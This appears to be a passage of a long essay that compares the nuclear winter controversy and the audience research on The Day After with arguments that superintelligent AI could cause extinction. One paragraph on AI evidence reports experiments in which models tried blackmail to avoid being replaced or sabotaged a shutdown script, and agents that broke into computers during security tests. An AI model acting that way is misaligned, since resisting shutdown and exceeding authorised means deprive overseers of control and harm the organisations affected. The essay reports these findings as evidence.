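Nuclear winter is the closest Cold War parallel to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that whoever builds a superintelligence will die along with everyone else. In both cases the apparent winner would suffer without any enemy action, and so would bystanders. Sagan warned that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia could collapse without a bomb falling on them. He also saw that the danger could deter only leaders who knew about it. He hoped that joint work by American and Soviet scientists, some of whom later had access to Gorbachev, would make sure they knew.

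But self-deterrence was least certain for the attack that strategists feared most, a strike on missile silos, many of which stand in open country. When the TTAPS group modelled a war that raised dust but no smoke, the temperature fell by 7°C at most. The group had also assumed that its baseline war would burn 500,000 square kilometres of forest. A later study, cited by Levi and Rothman, estimated that a 4,100-megaton attack on targets outside cities would burn at most 70,000. Sagan had partly answered this objection by pointing to military targets near cities, and he expected even the mildest cases to ruin harvests. The attacker would very probably have suffered badly, but whether it would have destroyed itself depended on fires that nobody could measure in advance.

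### Publicity before publication

Sagan described nuclear winter on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. A public conference opened in Washington the next day, three weeks before ABC broadcast *The Day After*. *Science* did not publish the paper until 23 December. In Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), Porter, a publicist for the conference, attributed some of the coverage to luck. Reporters had come back from the American invasion of Grenada, where the military restricted what they could cover, and "quickly ran out of news".

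The article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that announcing the result in this order had harmed honest inquiry. The group could point out that nearly 100 scientists had reviewed the work at a closed meeting in April, and that others had made half a dozen supporting calculations. But outsiders heard the conclusions almost eight weeks before they could examine the inputs.

Sagan's handling of the uncertainties is easier to fault. He wrote that a National Academy of Sciences panel had reached similar conclusions, but the panel did not publish its report until about a year later. Its baseline of 180 million tonnes of smoke was close to that of TTAPS, but it gave a range of 20 to 650 million. The report's chapter on natural comparisons, *Use of Climatic Effects of Volcanic Eruptions and Extraterrestrial Impacts*, found no unambiguous evidence from volcanoes or impacts for or against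 a serious effect on the climate. Sagan also knew that winds might reduce the northern cooling by about 30%, and left this out of his policy discussion "to provide a small margin of safety", though he also left out effects that might have kept the smoke aloft for longer. Safety margins make sense in engineering, but adding one to a forecast makes a later downward revision more likely.

### The 1986 reappraisal

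The revision came from two scientists who had helped to confirm the original result. In *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984), Covey, Schneider and Thompson used a three-dimensional model and found that temperatures in the middle of continents could drop well below freezing within days, whatever the season. But they kept the smoke in place for one to three weeks. Newer models included oceans, let the smoke drift, and let rain wash it out.

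*Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986), published in *Foreign Affairs*, gave a revised forecast in which summer cooling over northern mid-latitude land averaged a little over 10°C and the worst of it lasted weeks rather than months. Thompson and Schneider thought "nuclear fall" described this better than "nuclear winter", and they judged the chance of a global apocalypse "vanishingly low". They still considered nuclear war intolerable and expected hunger in countries far from the fighting.

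The TTAPS team did not accept that their result had shrunk. *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986) held that the newer models gave temperature drops very similar to the original ones. The two sides could disagree because the 1983 study contained two figures to compare with the new one. The public had heard about a drop of 30°C or more, and the new figure was less than half of that. But the 30°C was for a planet without oceans. Allowing for oceans roughly halves the average cooling of land, which brings it close to the new result.

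In *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1990) compared their 1983 forecast, restated as an average cooling of 10 to 25°C over land, with the 10 to 20°C that the latest models gave for a summer war. They now thought that cities contained much less timber than early studies had assumed, but that burning fuel gave off several times as much soot and that rain removed less of it straight away, so the corrections largely cancelled out. The group printed a range for every input, so a sceptic who found this convenient could redo the calculations.

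Their results did count against a sharp threshold, since the damage grew with the amount of smoke and there was no obvious point below which a war would be safe for the climate. They reported average July cooling of about 5°C for a small amount of smoke, 13°C for a medium amount and 22°C for a large one.

Some critics wanted to discard the whole subject. Seitz (1986) pronounced the theory dead in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes other critics from the period. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". Sagan had thanked Rathjens in *Foreign Affairs* for discussing or reviewing his article there. Kerry Emanuel, a climate scientist, wrote in *Nature* that the subject had become notorious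 for its lack of scientific integrity. These complaints about how scientists presented the research have some merit, but they do not show that the predicted cooling of 10 to 20°C is wrong, or that it would be harmless.

### One finding, opposite policies

People who accepted the science still disagreed about what to do. In *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), the political scientists Rueter and Kalil reviewed the strategic debate and found that both hawks and doves had responded in line with their existing beliefs. Hawks used the finding to argue for limited nuclear options, new weapons that would do less environmental damage, and missile defence. Doves used it to argue for mutual assured destruction, arms control or complete disarmament. Only the group that Rueter and Kalil called the "pragmatic Center" reasoned more flexibly.

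There was some logic to the hawks' reasoning, which took the older case for limited strikes and added the climate as a further reason to spare cities. Small, accurate warheads that explode underground would start few fires. Sagan had foreseen this response and disliked it, because such warheads would be "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon". He also argued that missile defence would not help, because even if only 5 to 30% of the warheads in a full exchange got through, enough cities might still burn to cause a nuclear winter.

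Neither camp had much visible effect on American planning. Rueter and Kalil observed that the Pentagon continued to seek missiles with large warheads and kept cities on its target lists. They also listed several notable books on nuclear strategy from 1989 and 1990 that contain no discussion of nuclear winter, including Weinberger's memoir of his years as defence secretary.

AI companies that expect to build superintelligence safely could likewise accept a warning and draw the opposite conclusion from the people who gave it.

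### What scientists still dispute

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), from Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that works for the US military, describes how research dwindled after the Cold War, revived in the 2000s and still attracts little government interest. Arsenals have shrunk a great deal since the Cold War. Robock (2010), a climate scientist who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, counted fewer than 10,000 deployed warheads, compared with a peak of 70,000 in the world's stockpiles, but held that a war between the United States and Russia could still cause one.

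Scientists understand the last part of the chain, from soot to cooling, fairly well. Coupe and co-workers (2019) simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot in two climate models of different design, and in both, much of the Northern Hemisphere froze in summer. That is more soot than the 105 million tonnes Turco and colleagues thought most likely in 1990, when the superpowers had far more warheads. The agreement between the models doesn't show whether a war today would put that much soot so high in the atmosphere.

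The main dispute is over the fires. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the burning of an urban area after a small nuclear explosion and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. When the team applied this result to a war between India and Pakistan, it found no nuclear winter. Robock and others objected that the team had modelled an American suburb with little to burn, quite unlike a dense South Asian city. In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the answer depended heavily on how much fuel a city contains. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 provided a partial test of the self-heating. It rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months as the sun warmed it, but the amount of smoke was only a tiny fraction of that in the war scenarios.

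The US National Academies returned to the subject in 2025, at the request of Congress. Their committee examined how nuclear weapons would cause fires and smoke, and how these would affect the climate, crops and societies. It found large gaps in the data and recommended more research rather than settling on one estimate of the cooling. The United Nations General Assembly has also created a scientific panel of 21 members, over the opposition of Britain, France and Russia. The panel's report is due in 2027. More than forty years after TTAPS, scientists can say that a large nuclear war might cause a global famine through its effect on the climate, but they cannot say how likely a given war is to do so.

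### The evidence behind AI extinction claims

The case that AI could cause human extinction starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's conceptual argument about training and motives. No superintelligence exists yet, so there are no observations of one to support the argument.

Surveys show that informed people, not only cranks, take the argument seriously. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while forecasters with strong track records put it at about 0.4%. But these estimates are opinions, and the opinions of researchers who have read the same argument are not independent evidence.

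Laboratory tests come closer to observation. In June 2025 Anthropic reported on experiments in which AI models worked for a fictional company and received information that it planned to replace them. Models from several developers often tried blackmail to prevent this. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to switch it off. Critics called such set-ups contrived. That objection is harder to make about the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. This evidence supports one step of the argument, that capable systems may pursue a task by means nobody authorised. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, or that nobody will learn to prevent that.

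The AI case has nothing like the table of smoke inputs. Levi and Rothman could reject the figure for area burned, substitute their own and see what followed. Thompson and Schneider could model the smoke as moving. Someone who doubts Yudkowsky and Soares can split their argument into steps and give each a probability, but no equivalent of a fire test or weather record will show which number is right, so two people who disagree about the motives of a machine that nobody has built may go on disagreeing.

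The contrast has limits, because even with physical inputs, estimates of the smoke in a nuclear winter spanned an eighty-fold range, and nobody could test the whole theory either. Sagan remarked that the long-term effects of nuclear war were not open to experiment, "at least not more than once". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think humanity gets only one try at superintelligence.

They also argue that critics put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Developers cannot explain what goes on inside the systems they train, so the lack of a good model is a reason not to build something smarter than its makers. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement also place the burden on developers. This seems right as a case for caution, but it does not justify the "easy call" that Yudkowsky and Soares make about extinction. People trust a strong chess program to win because they have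 watched such programs win thousands of games, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

Such confidence could damage credibility if the estimate later came down. Sagan had begun his *Foreign Affairs* article by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than others, and Seitz opened his attack with that sentence. When the forecast became less severe, critics treated it as refuted, although the predicted cooling was still about enough to destroy the American grain harvest. In 1991, Sagan warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across South Asia, and he lost more credibility when the smoke stayed too low to do so. Arms control continued despite the revised forecast, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty thirteen months after Seitz declared nuclear winter dead.

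Yudkowsky and Soares have less room to revise their claims than Sagan had. If researchers who now share their fears lowered their estimate of the risk to 10%, that would still be ample reason for a general halt. But a careful company could again argue that it should build advanced AI first, because Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to that argument requires a risk close to certainty. Opponents would also quote the pair's assurance that they were not exaggerating. Campaigners who say 10% today could lower their estimate to 3% with much less embarrassment.

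A clear revision may never come, though, because the prediction is about superintelligence, and nothing weaker systems do can refute it. Years without a disaster would not affect the book's argument, but they could still persuade the public that the book was wrong.

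## Televised nuclear war and its audiences

Few Americans read the TTAPS paper, but around 100 million watched *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The campaigners' first premise is that stories like this one convinced people that nobody could win a nuclear war. Claims about a film's influence are rarely tested properly, but ABC publicised *The Day After* so far in advance that several teams of researchers had time to interview people before and after the broadcast.

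### What the dramas showed and left out

Peter Watkins made *The War Game* for the BBC in 1965. It lasts 47 minutes and looks like newsreel footage of a nuclear attack on Kent, in south-east England. A firestorm suffocates people in the streets of Rochester, and police shoot the most badly burned victims and later execute looters. Between these scenes, passers-by answer questions about radiation and show that they know very little about it. The story ends at the first Christmas after the attack.

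In November 1965 the BBC announced that it would not broadcast *The War Game*, which it called "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting". It said that the decision was its own, but its chairman, Lord Normanbrook, had first shown the film to senior civil servants, and historians still argue about how far they influenced him. The film went to cinemas instead and won an Academy Award for best documentary. The BBC did not broadcast it until July 1985. Until then it mostly reached people who sought it out, often at film clubs and meetings of peace groups.

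*Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) quotes Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, as saying that he would not have made it for cinemas because he "did not want to preach to the converted". He wanted to reach viewers who were waiting for a rerun of *The Flying Nun*.

His film is set around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence, Kansas, a realistic target because the region has many missile silos. It follows a doctor, a farming family preparing for a wedding, and airmen from a missile base, while a crisis in Germany worsens in the background. After the attack, the farmer scoffs at official advice to scrape the radioactive topsoil off his fields, and squatters kill him. His daughter dies of radiation sickness. In the last scene the doctor, also dying, weeps in the ruins of his house. None of the characters expresses a political opinion or objects to nuclear weapons,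 and viewers never find out which side fired first.

The film-makers went without the Pentagon's help because it insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for starting the war. They did remove a reference to the Pershing missiles that supporters of deterrence considered inflammatory. Because the film named no culprit, viewers could not blame the disaster on one government. The president of the American Security Council, a think tank that favoured deterrence, complained that a film in which deterrence fails is itself a political statement. The complaint was fair, though it is hard to see how else a film about nuclear war could begin. Meyer gave up the pretence of neutrality before the broadcast, when he told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". He meant that officials had been telling Americans they could survive a nuclear war.

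Advertisers were nervous. ABC cut a planned four-hour series to about two hours, offered to put most of the commercials before the first explosion, and kept the buyers' names secret so that conservative groups could not lobby them. It sold every slot, reportedly for less than its original asking price of $135,000 per 30 seconds.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million, while Overpeck gives about 100 million. The ratings counted homes rather than people. About 39 million homes tuned in, which was 46% of American homes with a television and 62% of those with a set switched on at the time. The lower estimate therefore implies 2.1 viewers per home and the higher one 2.6. By either estimate, no television film had ever had a larger audience.

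ABC followed the film with a live 90-minute edition of its discussion programme *Viewpoint*. The host, Ted Koppel, interviewed George Shultz, the secretary of state, and then turned to a panel of Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Brent Scowcroft, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel, and Sagan. Sagan told viewers that a real war would be worse than the film because of nuclear winter. Kissinger asked, "Are we to make policy by scaring ourselves to death?" Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, notes that Koppel repeatedly asked what an ordinary citizen could do, and that nobody gave him a useful answer. Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies. When a member of the studio audience brought up the nuclear freeze, another asked whether everything in the film could still happen under a freeze. Sagan replied that a freeze would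 be an excellent first step.

Shultz's appearance fitted a White House plan. Underwood (2011), in *The Apocalypse will be Televised*, found records of a three-part strategy for limiting the damage from films like this one. Officials would repeat that mutual assured destruction was the best way to prevent a war, Shultz and Weinberger would go on television to reassure people, and the administration would be ready to accuse its critics of communist sympathies.

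*Threads*, directed by Mick Jackson and written by Barry Hines, is bleaker than *The Day After*. Almost seven million people watched it on BBC2 on 23 September 1984. It follows a young Sheffield couple who are expecting a baby, and a group of council officials who try to run the city from a basement until they die there. Jackson included nuclear winter, which *The Day After* leaves out, and continued the story for thirteen years after the attack, by which time Britain's population has fallen to medieval levels and the children can barely speak.

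All three dramas focus on the people who are bombed and barely show the leaders who decide to use the bombs. As a result, they powerfully depict what a nuclear war would do but give viewers almost no basis for judging how to prevent one.

### Attention

A film can make people think about a subject, change their beliefs about it or what they want done, or get them to act. *The Day After* clearly made people think about nuclear war. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies of how adults responded to the threat of nuclear war, many of them prompted by the broadcast, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She concluded that the broadcast's largest effect was to make the issue more prominent in people's minds. People said they spent more time thinking about nuclear war than before, but the effect faded after several weeks.

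People did not have to see *The Day After* to be affected by it. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast and found, as Fiske reports, that people thought about nuclear war more if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Many of the changes they found appeared in the whole sample, not only in viewers, and they attributed this partly to the widely publicised controversy around the film.

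They may be right, but the timing makes it hard to be sure. The Pershing deployment and the Soviet walkout from Geneva came within days of the broadcast, and people who missed the film heard that news too. Surveys taken before and after the broadcast cannot fully separate the film's effect from the news's. The same problem affects the most striking poll from that winter. In early December 1983, according to Powell, 18% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's top concern, twice the average for the year, though 52% still named the economy.

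The film's emotional effect was also strong but brief. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) gave 37 volunteers mood questionnaires immediately before and after they watched. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale of 20 to 80, and depression and hostility rose as well. Nineteen of the volunteers answered again three days later, and their anxiety had returned to its starting level. The group was small and mostly college-educated, a third of them were already active on the issue, and the later mood of the 18 who dropped out is unknown. Daniel and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a film about woodworking shop accidents raised men's anxiety by 14 points, compared with 11 points for men who watched *The Day After*.

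Drawing people's attention to nuclear war also doesn't determine how they respond. Fiske describes a general finding in psychology that people who dwell on an issue tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. Antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war a great deal, but so, probably, did survivalists, who considered it likely and built shelters.

### Beliefs about nuclear war

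People did learn something from the film, or at least came away with a grimmer picture. In two studies in Fiske's review that measured this directly, people were considerably more pessimistic after the broadcast about shelters, medical care, food supplies, social order, their own survival and rebuilding the country. The young and the politically inexperienced were especially likely to say that they had learned a lot.

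This is the best evidence for the campaigners' first premise, but most Americans already believed what the film was supposed to teach them. In Gallup polls, the share who rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor had risen from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% by 1983. When the Los Angeles Times asked in March 1982 whether people would want to survive an all-out nuclear war, 53% said no. By November 1985 the figure had risen to 63%. The film may have contributed, along with the theory of nuclear winter, *Threads* and the news of those years. Powell thinks the film confirmed what most people already knew. Some students in Denver who had read about nuclear winter complained that the film made the bombs look too survivable.

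The long rise since the 1950s is consistent with a more modest version of the premise. In the early 1950s, 68% of Americans thought the military could protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Thirty years later, most believed neither. Fiske suggests that they had come to see the Soviet Union as ahead in the arms race and to doubt that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. Decades of novels and films may also have contributed to the change, an effect that a study of one broadcast would not detect.

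Fear of nuclear war was about as high in 1983 as in 1982, the year before the film, when it is sometimes said to have peaked. Powell collected 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 about whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. In 1982, an average of 40% of people thought so, compared with 39% in 1983, after which the figure mostly fell, to 22.5% in 1991. The questions differed in wording and in the number of years they covered, so a one-point gap means very little. Wording matters a lot on this subject. Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Underwood reports what seems to be the same poll as three quarters expecting one in their lifetime, which is much less alarming.

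Worry about nuclear war, as distinct from expectation of it, rose during 1983, but nearly all of the increase came before the film was broadcast. When pollsters for Time magazine asked the same question several times that year, the share of people who said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51% in June, 59% in September, three weeks after the Soviet air force shot down the Korean airliner, and 60% in December, after the broadcast.

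### Policy preferences

*The Day After* had no measurable effect on what people wanted their government to do. Fiske cites fourteen papers that found essentially no change in attitudes to arms control or defence spending, or in trust in the government's handling of war and peace. The researchers surveyed national, local and classroom samples, using different questions, from minutes to months after the broadcast. Researchers who studied a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1970 had found the same pattern, with viewers more anxious but their policy preferences unchanged.

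One of the national studies found a small effect opposite to the one activists hoped for. Crossen and colleagues, including William Adams of George Washington University, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening it aired. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change, but Reagan benefited from a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people tend to support their leader when they feel under threat. Overpeck mentions a poll, reported in Time, in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies and fewer expected a nuclear war after watching the film.

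A partial explanation is that the film had little room to change minds. Polls found that about 77% to 80% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, but a similar proportion suspected that the Soviet Union would not keep to one. In terms of the assurance game, most Americans already preferred restraint if the other side was restrained, but they did not trust that it would be. The film's depiction of destruction in Kansas gave them no information about whether Moscow would honour an agreement.

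That cannot be the whole explanation, because opinion can stay the same even when it is evenly divided. In February 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a miniseries in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. Adams surveyed its audience too. EPPC, a conservative think tank in Washington, reported that 49% of his sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job before the series and 50% afterwards (EPPC 1987).

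People also judged *The Day After* by the opinions they brought to it. Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme interviewed about the film. Both saw it as an argument against nuclear arms. The Levys, who supported deterrence, therefore called it propaganda, while the Bartons, who supported the nuclear freeze, hoped it would shock complacent people.

The main exception is *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985), which surveyed 63 undergraduates before and after the film and 316 who had not seen it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable to nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggests that the publicity got non-viewers thinking about nuclear war without the images that made viewers recoil. That is possible, but 63 students at one showing are weak evidence against fourteen papers, and people can feel worse about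 a weapon without changing their minds about policy.

### Political action

Accounts of the public's immediate reaction conflict. Overpeck writes that White House switchboard operators needed a day to count the calls they received, and that ABC's switchboards reported about 1,000, mostly in favour of the film. Fiske, drawing on earlier work by Schofield and Pavelchak, writes that there was no flood of calls or letters to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers. Both may describe the same modest response, since a thousand calls to ABC is one for every 100,000 viewers. The telephone lines that volunteers had set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

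Many of the people who took action after the film wanted information, and rang an antinuclear group's toll-free number or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, an organisation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons. Existing groups benefited somewhat from this interest, since freeze campaigners had organised viewing parties and vigils around the broadcast. Crossen and colleagues examined contacts with the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not started a new movement.

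Schofield and Pavelchak's findings are the most mixed, and they partly disagree with Fiske's. After the broadcast, their respondents were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched it. But they also rated their own ability to make a difference lower and had less desire to survive a war. Fiske's review found essentially no change in political efficacy, the belief that one's actions can influence events. The household survey deserves some weight because it measured efficacy before and after the film, but one survey cannot settle the disagreement.

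If viewers' sense of efficacy did fall, that matters more than the rise in their good intentions. Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed only slightly from other Americans in their opinions. They stood out because they often thought about nuclear war and believed that citizens could prevent it. The film gave viewers plenty to think about, but neither it nor *Viewpoint* gave them a reason to believe that citizens could prevent nuclear war.

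### Common knowledge without changed minds

Harris's case for films rests on common knowledge, so it does not require attitudes to change, and it could work in principle. Suppose 80 out of 100 people want a halt, but each believes only 30 do and will speak up only if at least 50 others seem to agree. None of them will speak up until something, such as a broadcast, makes the true number obvious to everyone. Then all 80 will, even though a survey would find their opinions unchanged. Fourteen papers showing that policy preferences stayed the same therefore do not refute Harris's argument.

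This explanation requires that people initially underestimated how many others agreed with them, but in 1983 they had little reason to. Pollsters had been reporting large majorities in favor of a mutual nuclear freeze, and up to a million people had rallied in New York in June 1982. The limited evidence on friends' opinions, mostly from college students, suggested that people assumed their friends shared their views on nuclear war.

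Viewers also learned less about each other from watching the film together than Harris's argument requires. They could be sure that their neighbours had seen Kansas City burn, but they could not tell what their neighbours had concluded from it. The Levys and the Bartons both knew that the whole country was watching, but one family expected this to weaken national defences and the other expected it to start a movement.

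Schofield and Pavelchak's finding on efficacy is the closest thing to a test of whether the broadcast showed frightened people how many others shared their fear. If it had, they should have felt more able to change things, but they felt less able. The test isn't decisive, because the finding concerns people's confidence in themselves rather than their guesses about what others believed. The film may have shown viewers that others were afraid while also making them feel hopeless, with the hopelessness having the stronger effect.

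Harris's case is stronger for officials. Because so many voters were watching at the same moment, the administration could not ignore the film, and Shultz had to answer it on the same channel that evening. He called nuclear war "simply not acceptable", said that the only purpose of nuclear weapons was to make sure that nobody used them, and promised that the government wanted fewer of them. A poll or a scientific paper would probably not have put a secretary of state on air at that hour. But he presented all of this as what American policy had been for decades, so he could reply without conceding anything. Surveys of the public cannot show how the film affected Reagan, who had seen it privately in October.

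### A smaller audience for AI

At least a third of Americans watched *The Day After* on one night, while about one in 3,400 paid to see *The AI Doc* in a cinema, not counting home viewers. The cinema-goers had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they were much more like the audience for *The War Game* than like Meyer's viewer waiting for *The Flying Nun*.

Going back to television would not solve this. In 1983 three networks shared most of the American audience, and Underwood describes how cable channels, video recorders and the remote control were already drawing viewers away from them. Today only the Super Bowl regularly brings 100 million Americans to the same programme. An online video can eventually reach that many people and may teach them just as well, but it is much worse at creating common knowledge. Its viewers watch on different days and see only a view count, so they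 can't tell whether their neighbours or their senator have watched it.

In other respects the 1983 studies may be too discouraging a guide. Fiske argued that *The Day After* had no effect on policy preferences because these come from lifelong values and loyalties, not media persuasion. Americans had been arguing about the bomb for 38 years by then. Most Americans today have had far less time to form a view of superintelligence, and the people who learned most from the film were those who had thought least about nuclear war.

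The gap that Harris's argument requires may also exist for AI. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence held back, and many of them may not know that they are in the majority. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking people what they want and what they think most other people want, before and after they see a film like *The AI Doc*.

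## What Reagan and Gorbachev took from the stories

The campaigners' account depends more on Reagan than on the other hundred million viewers of *The Day After*, but the researchers who questioned viewers could not question him. If the film changed the mind of the man who signed the INF Treaty, it hardly matters that it did not change public opinion on policy. Reagan kept a diary throughout his presidency and published a memoir afterwards, so anyone can check claims about what he wrote.

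### The diary, the memoir and the telegram

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983, six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called it "powerfully done" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". Edmund Morris, his authorised biographer, found no other such admission in Reagan's papers. Reagan could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes", but he felt that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

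When Raskin quoted this sentence on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, he left out the deterrent. In his version, Reagan resolved to do "all we can to see that we never have nuclear war", which a disarmament campaign could have said. In the full sentence, Reagan wanted both to prevent nuclear war and to keep a nuclear deterrent, a position Weinberger could have endorsed. Raskin also said that Reagan had screened the film for his national security advisers, but the diary entry mentions no other viewers.

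In his 1990 memoir, *An American Life*, Reagan mentions the film while describing a briefing on American war plans that he received in November 1983. He writes that the events in the briefing resembled those in the film in several ways, and that he thought people at the Pentagon who still called a nuclear war winnable were crazy. Raskin said that the memoir described how the film had changed Reagan's thinking, so that he no longer believed the United States could win a nuclear war. But Reagan does not write that he had ever believed this, or that the film had changed his mind. The passage also does not say that the film led directly to the treaty, although people online often claim that he wrote this.

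Craig (2023), in *'The Day After'*, quotes Reagan as if he had written at one time that the briefing was a "most sobering" experience and that its events paralleled the ABC movie. The "most sobering" remark is from his diary, but the comparison with the film is from his memoir, seven years later.

Meyer, the film's director, called another popular story a myth in a 2010 interview. In that story, the White House sent him a telegram after the treaty saying that his movie had played a part in it. He traced the sentiment to a letter from a friend.

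### What Reagan already believed

A year and a half before Reagan saw the film, he had already told reporters what it supposedly taught him. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that at a press conference in March 1982 he said he didn't believe a nuclear war could have any winners and that "everybody would be a loser". On 17 April he said in a radio address from Camp David that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the transcript at the Reagan Library (1982). He said that every American government of the nuclear age had had to recognise this. Council for Livable World's *Reagan on Nuclear War* credits the line to his 1984 State of the Union address. He did repeat it then, but readers who think he said it there first will date it after the film and may conclude that the film prompted it.

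In the same address Reagan told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you", but rejected the freeze that most of them wanted. He said a freeze would be fine if the two sides were equal, but they were not, so the United States had to modernise its forces before negotiating reductions. He shared the campaigners' first premise and, within a few minutes, used it to argue against a halt.

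Reagan had political reasons for speaking up that spring. In his *Diary Entry* (1982) for 3 April he noted that the argument about a freeze was "heating up", and Air & Space Forces Magazine treats his remarks as backtracking after officials had alarmed the public with talk of fighting a nuclear war. But he had also just learned more about what such a war would involve. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, on 26 February 1982 he received his first full briefing on the plans for attacking the Soviet Union and on how Soviet forces could retaliate. The briefing outline put American deaths from a massive attack at up to 80 million without civil defence. The following week officials rehearsed a nuclear war, with a former secretary of state, William Rogers, playing the president. Nobody has found a record of Reagan's reaction, but the Archive considers it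 possible that the briefings strengthened an aversion he had held for years.

Several writers trace that aversion back much further. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* says Reagan loathed nuclear weapons from August 1945 and joined antinuclear politics in Hollywood. PBS's *Reagan, Part 2* describes how a July 1979 visit to the air-defence headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain reinforced his dislike of relying on retaliation alone. Anderson and Anderson's *Reagan's Secret War* dates his first recorded public wish to eliminate all nuclear weapons to 23 March 1982. These sources are sympathetic to Reagan. Heritage is a conservative think tank, and Martin Anderson was a longtime friend who had advised him on economics. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, is less admiring and stresses how little interest the new administration took in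 arms control, but he too grants that Reagan had personal qualms about the weapons. He thinks anticommunism and hawkish colleagues outweighed those qualms.

In March 1983 Reagan acted on his qualms about nuclear weapons by calling for research into missile defence, which should interest anyone who hopes that a frightened leader will stop building things. In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), he allowed that the threat of retaliation had worked for more than three decades, then asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Ryan (2010), drawing on the Reagan Library archives, lists among the president's core beliefs both the total abolition of nuclear weapons and a distrust of mutual assured destruction that made missile defence necessary. Reagan thought abolition and missile defence went together, but Soviet leaders saw his proposal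 as a new arms programme.

### The Reagan reversal

Even if the film did not give Reagan the belief, it may have moved him to act on it. The political scientist Beth Fischer made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). She held that Reagan himself turned American policy towards Moscow from confrontation to a search for dialogue in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office. In her account, several shocks in the autumn of 1983, including the film, the war-plan briefing and Able Archer, made the danger of nuclear war vivid to him.

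| Date | Event | What Reagan said or wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 1982 | Radio address | A nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| 23 March 1983 | Missile-defence speech | Scientists should make nuclear missiles obsolete |
| 16 July 1983 | Radio address on arms reduction | "Today I want to talk to you about peace" |
| 1 September 1983 | Soviet fighter shoots down the Korean airliner | A "crime against humanity" |
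| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* | "Greatly depressed"; the country needs a deterrent |
| 22 October 1983 | Radio address on arms reduction | "No issue concerns me more" |
| 7–11 November 1983 | Able Archer 83 | Nothing about Soviet alarm until later |
| 18 November 1983 | War-plan briefing | "A most sobering experience" |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film | Shultz answers for the government |
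| 16 January 1984 | Speech on relations with Moscow | Reducing the risk of war is "priority number one" |

The January speech did sound different from the "evil empire" speech of ten months earlier. Reagan spoke of common interests and said he dreamed of a day when nobody had nuclear weapons. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and finding plenty to talk about. Fischer's dating also rules out the explanation that Reagan was responding to Gorbachev, who was not yet in power.

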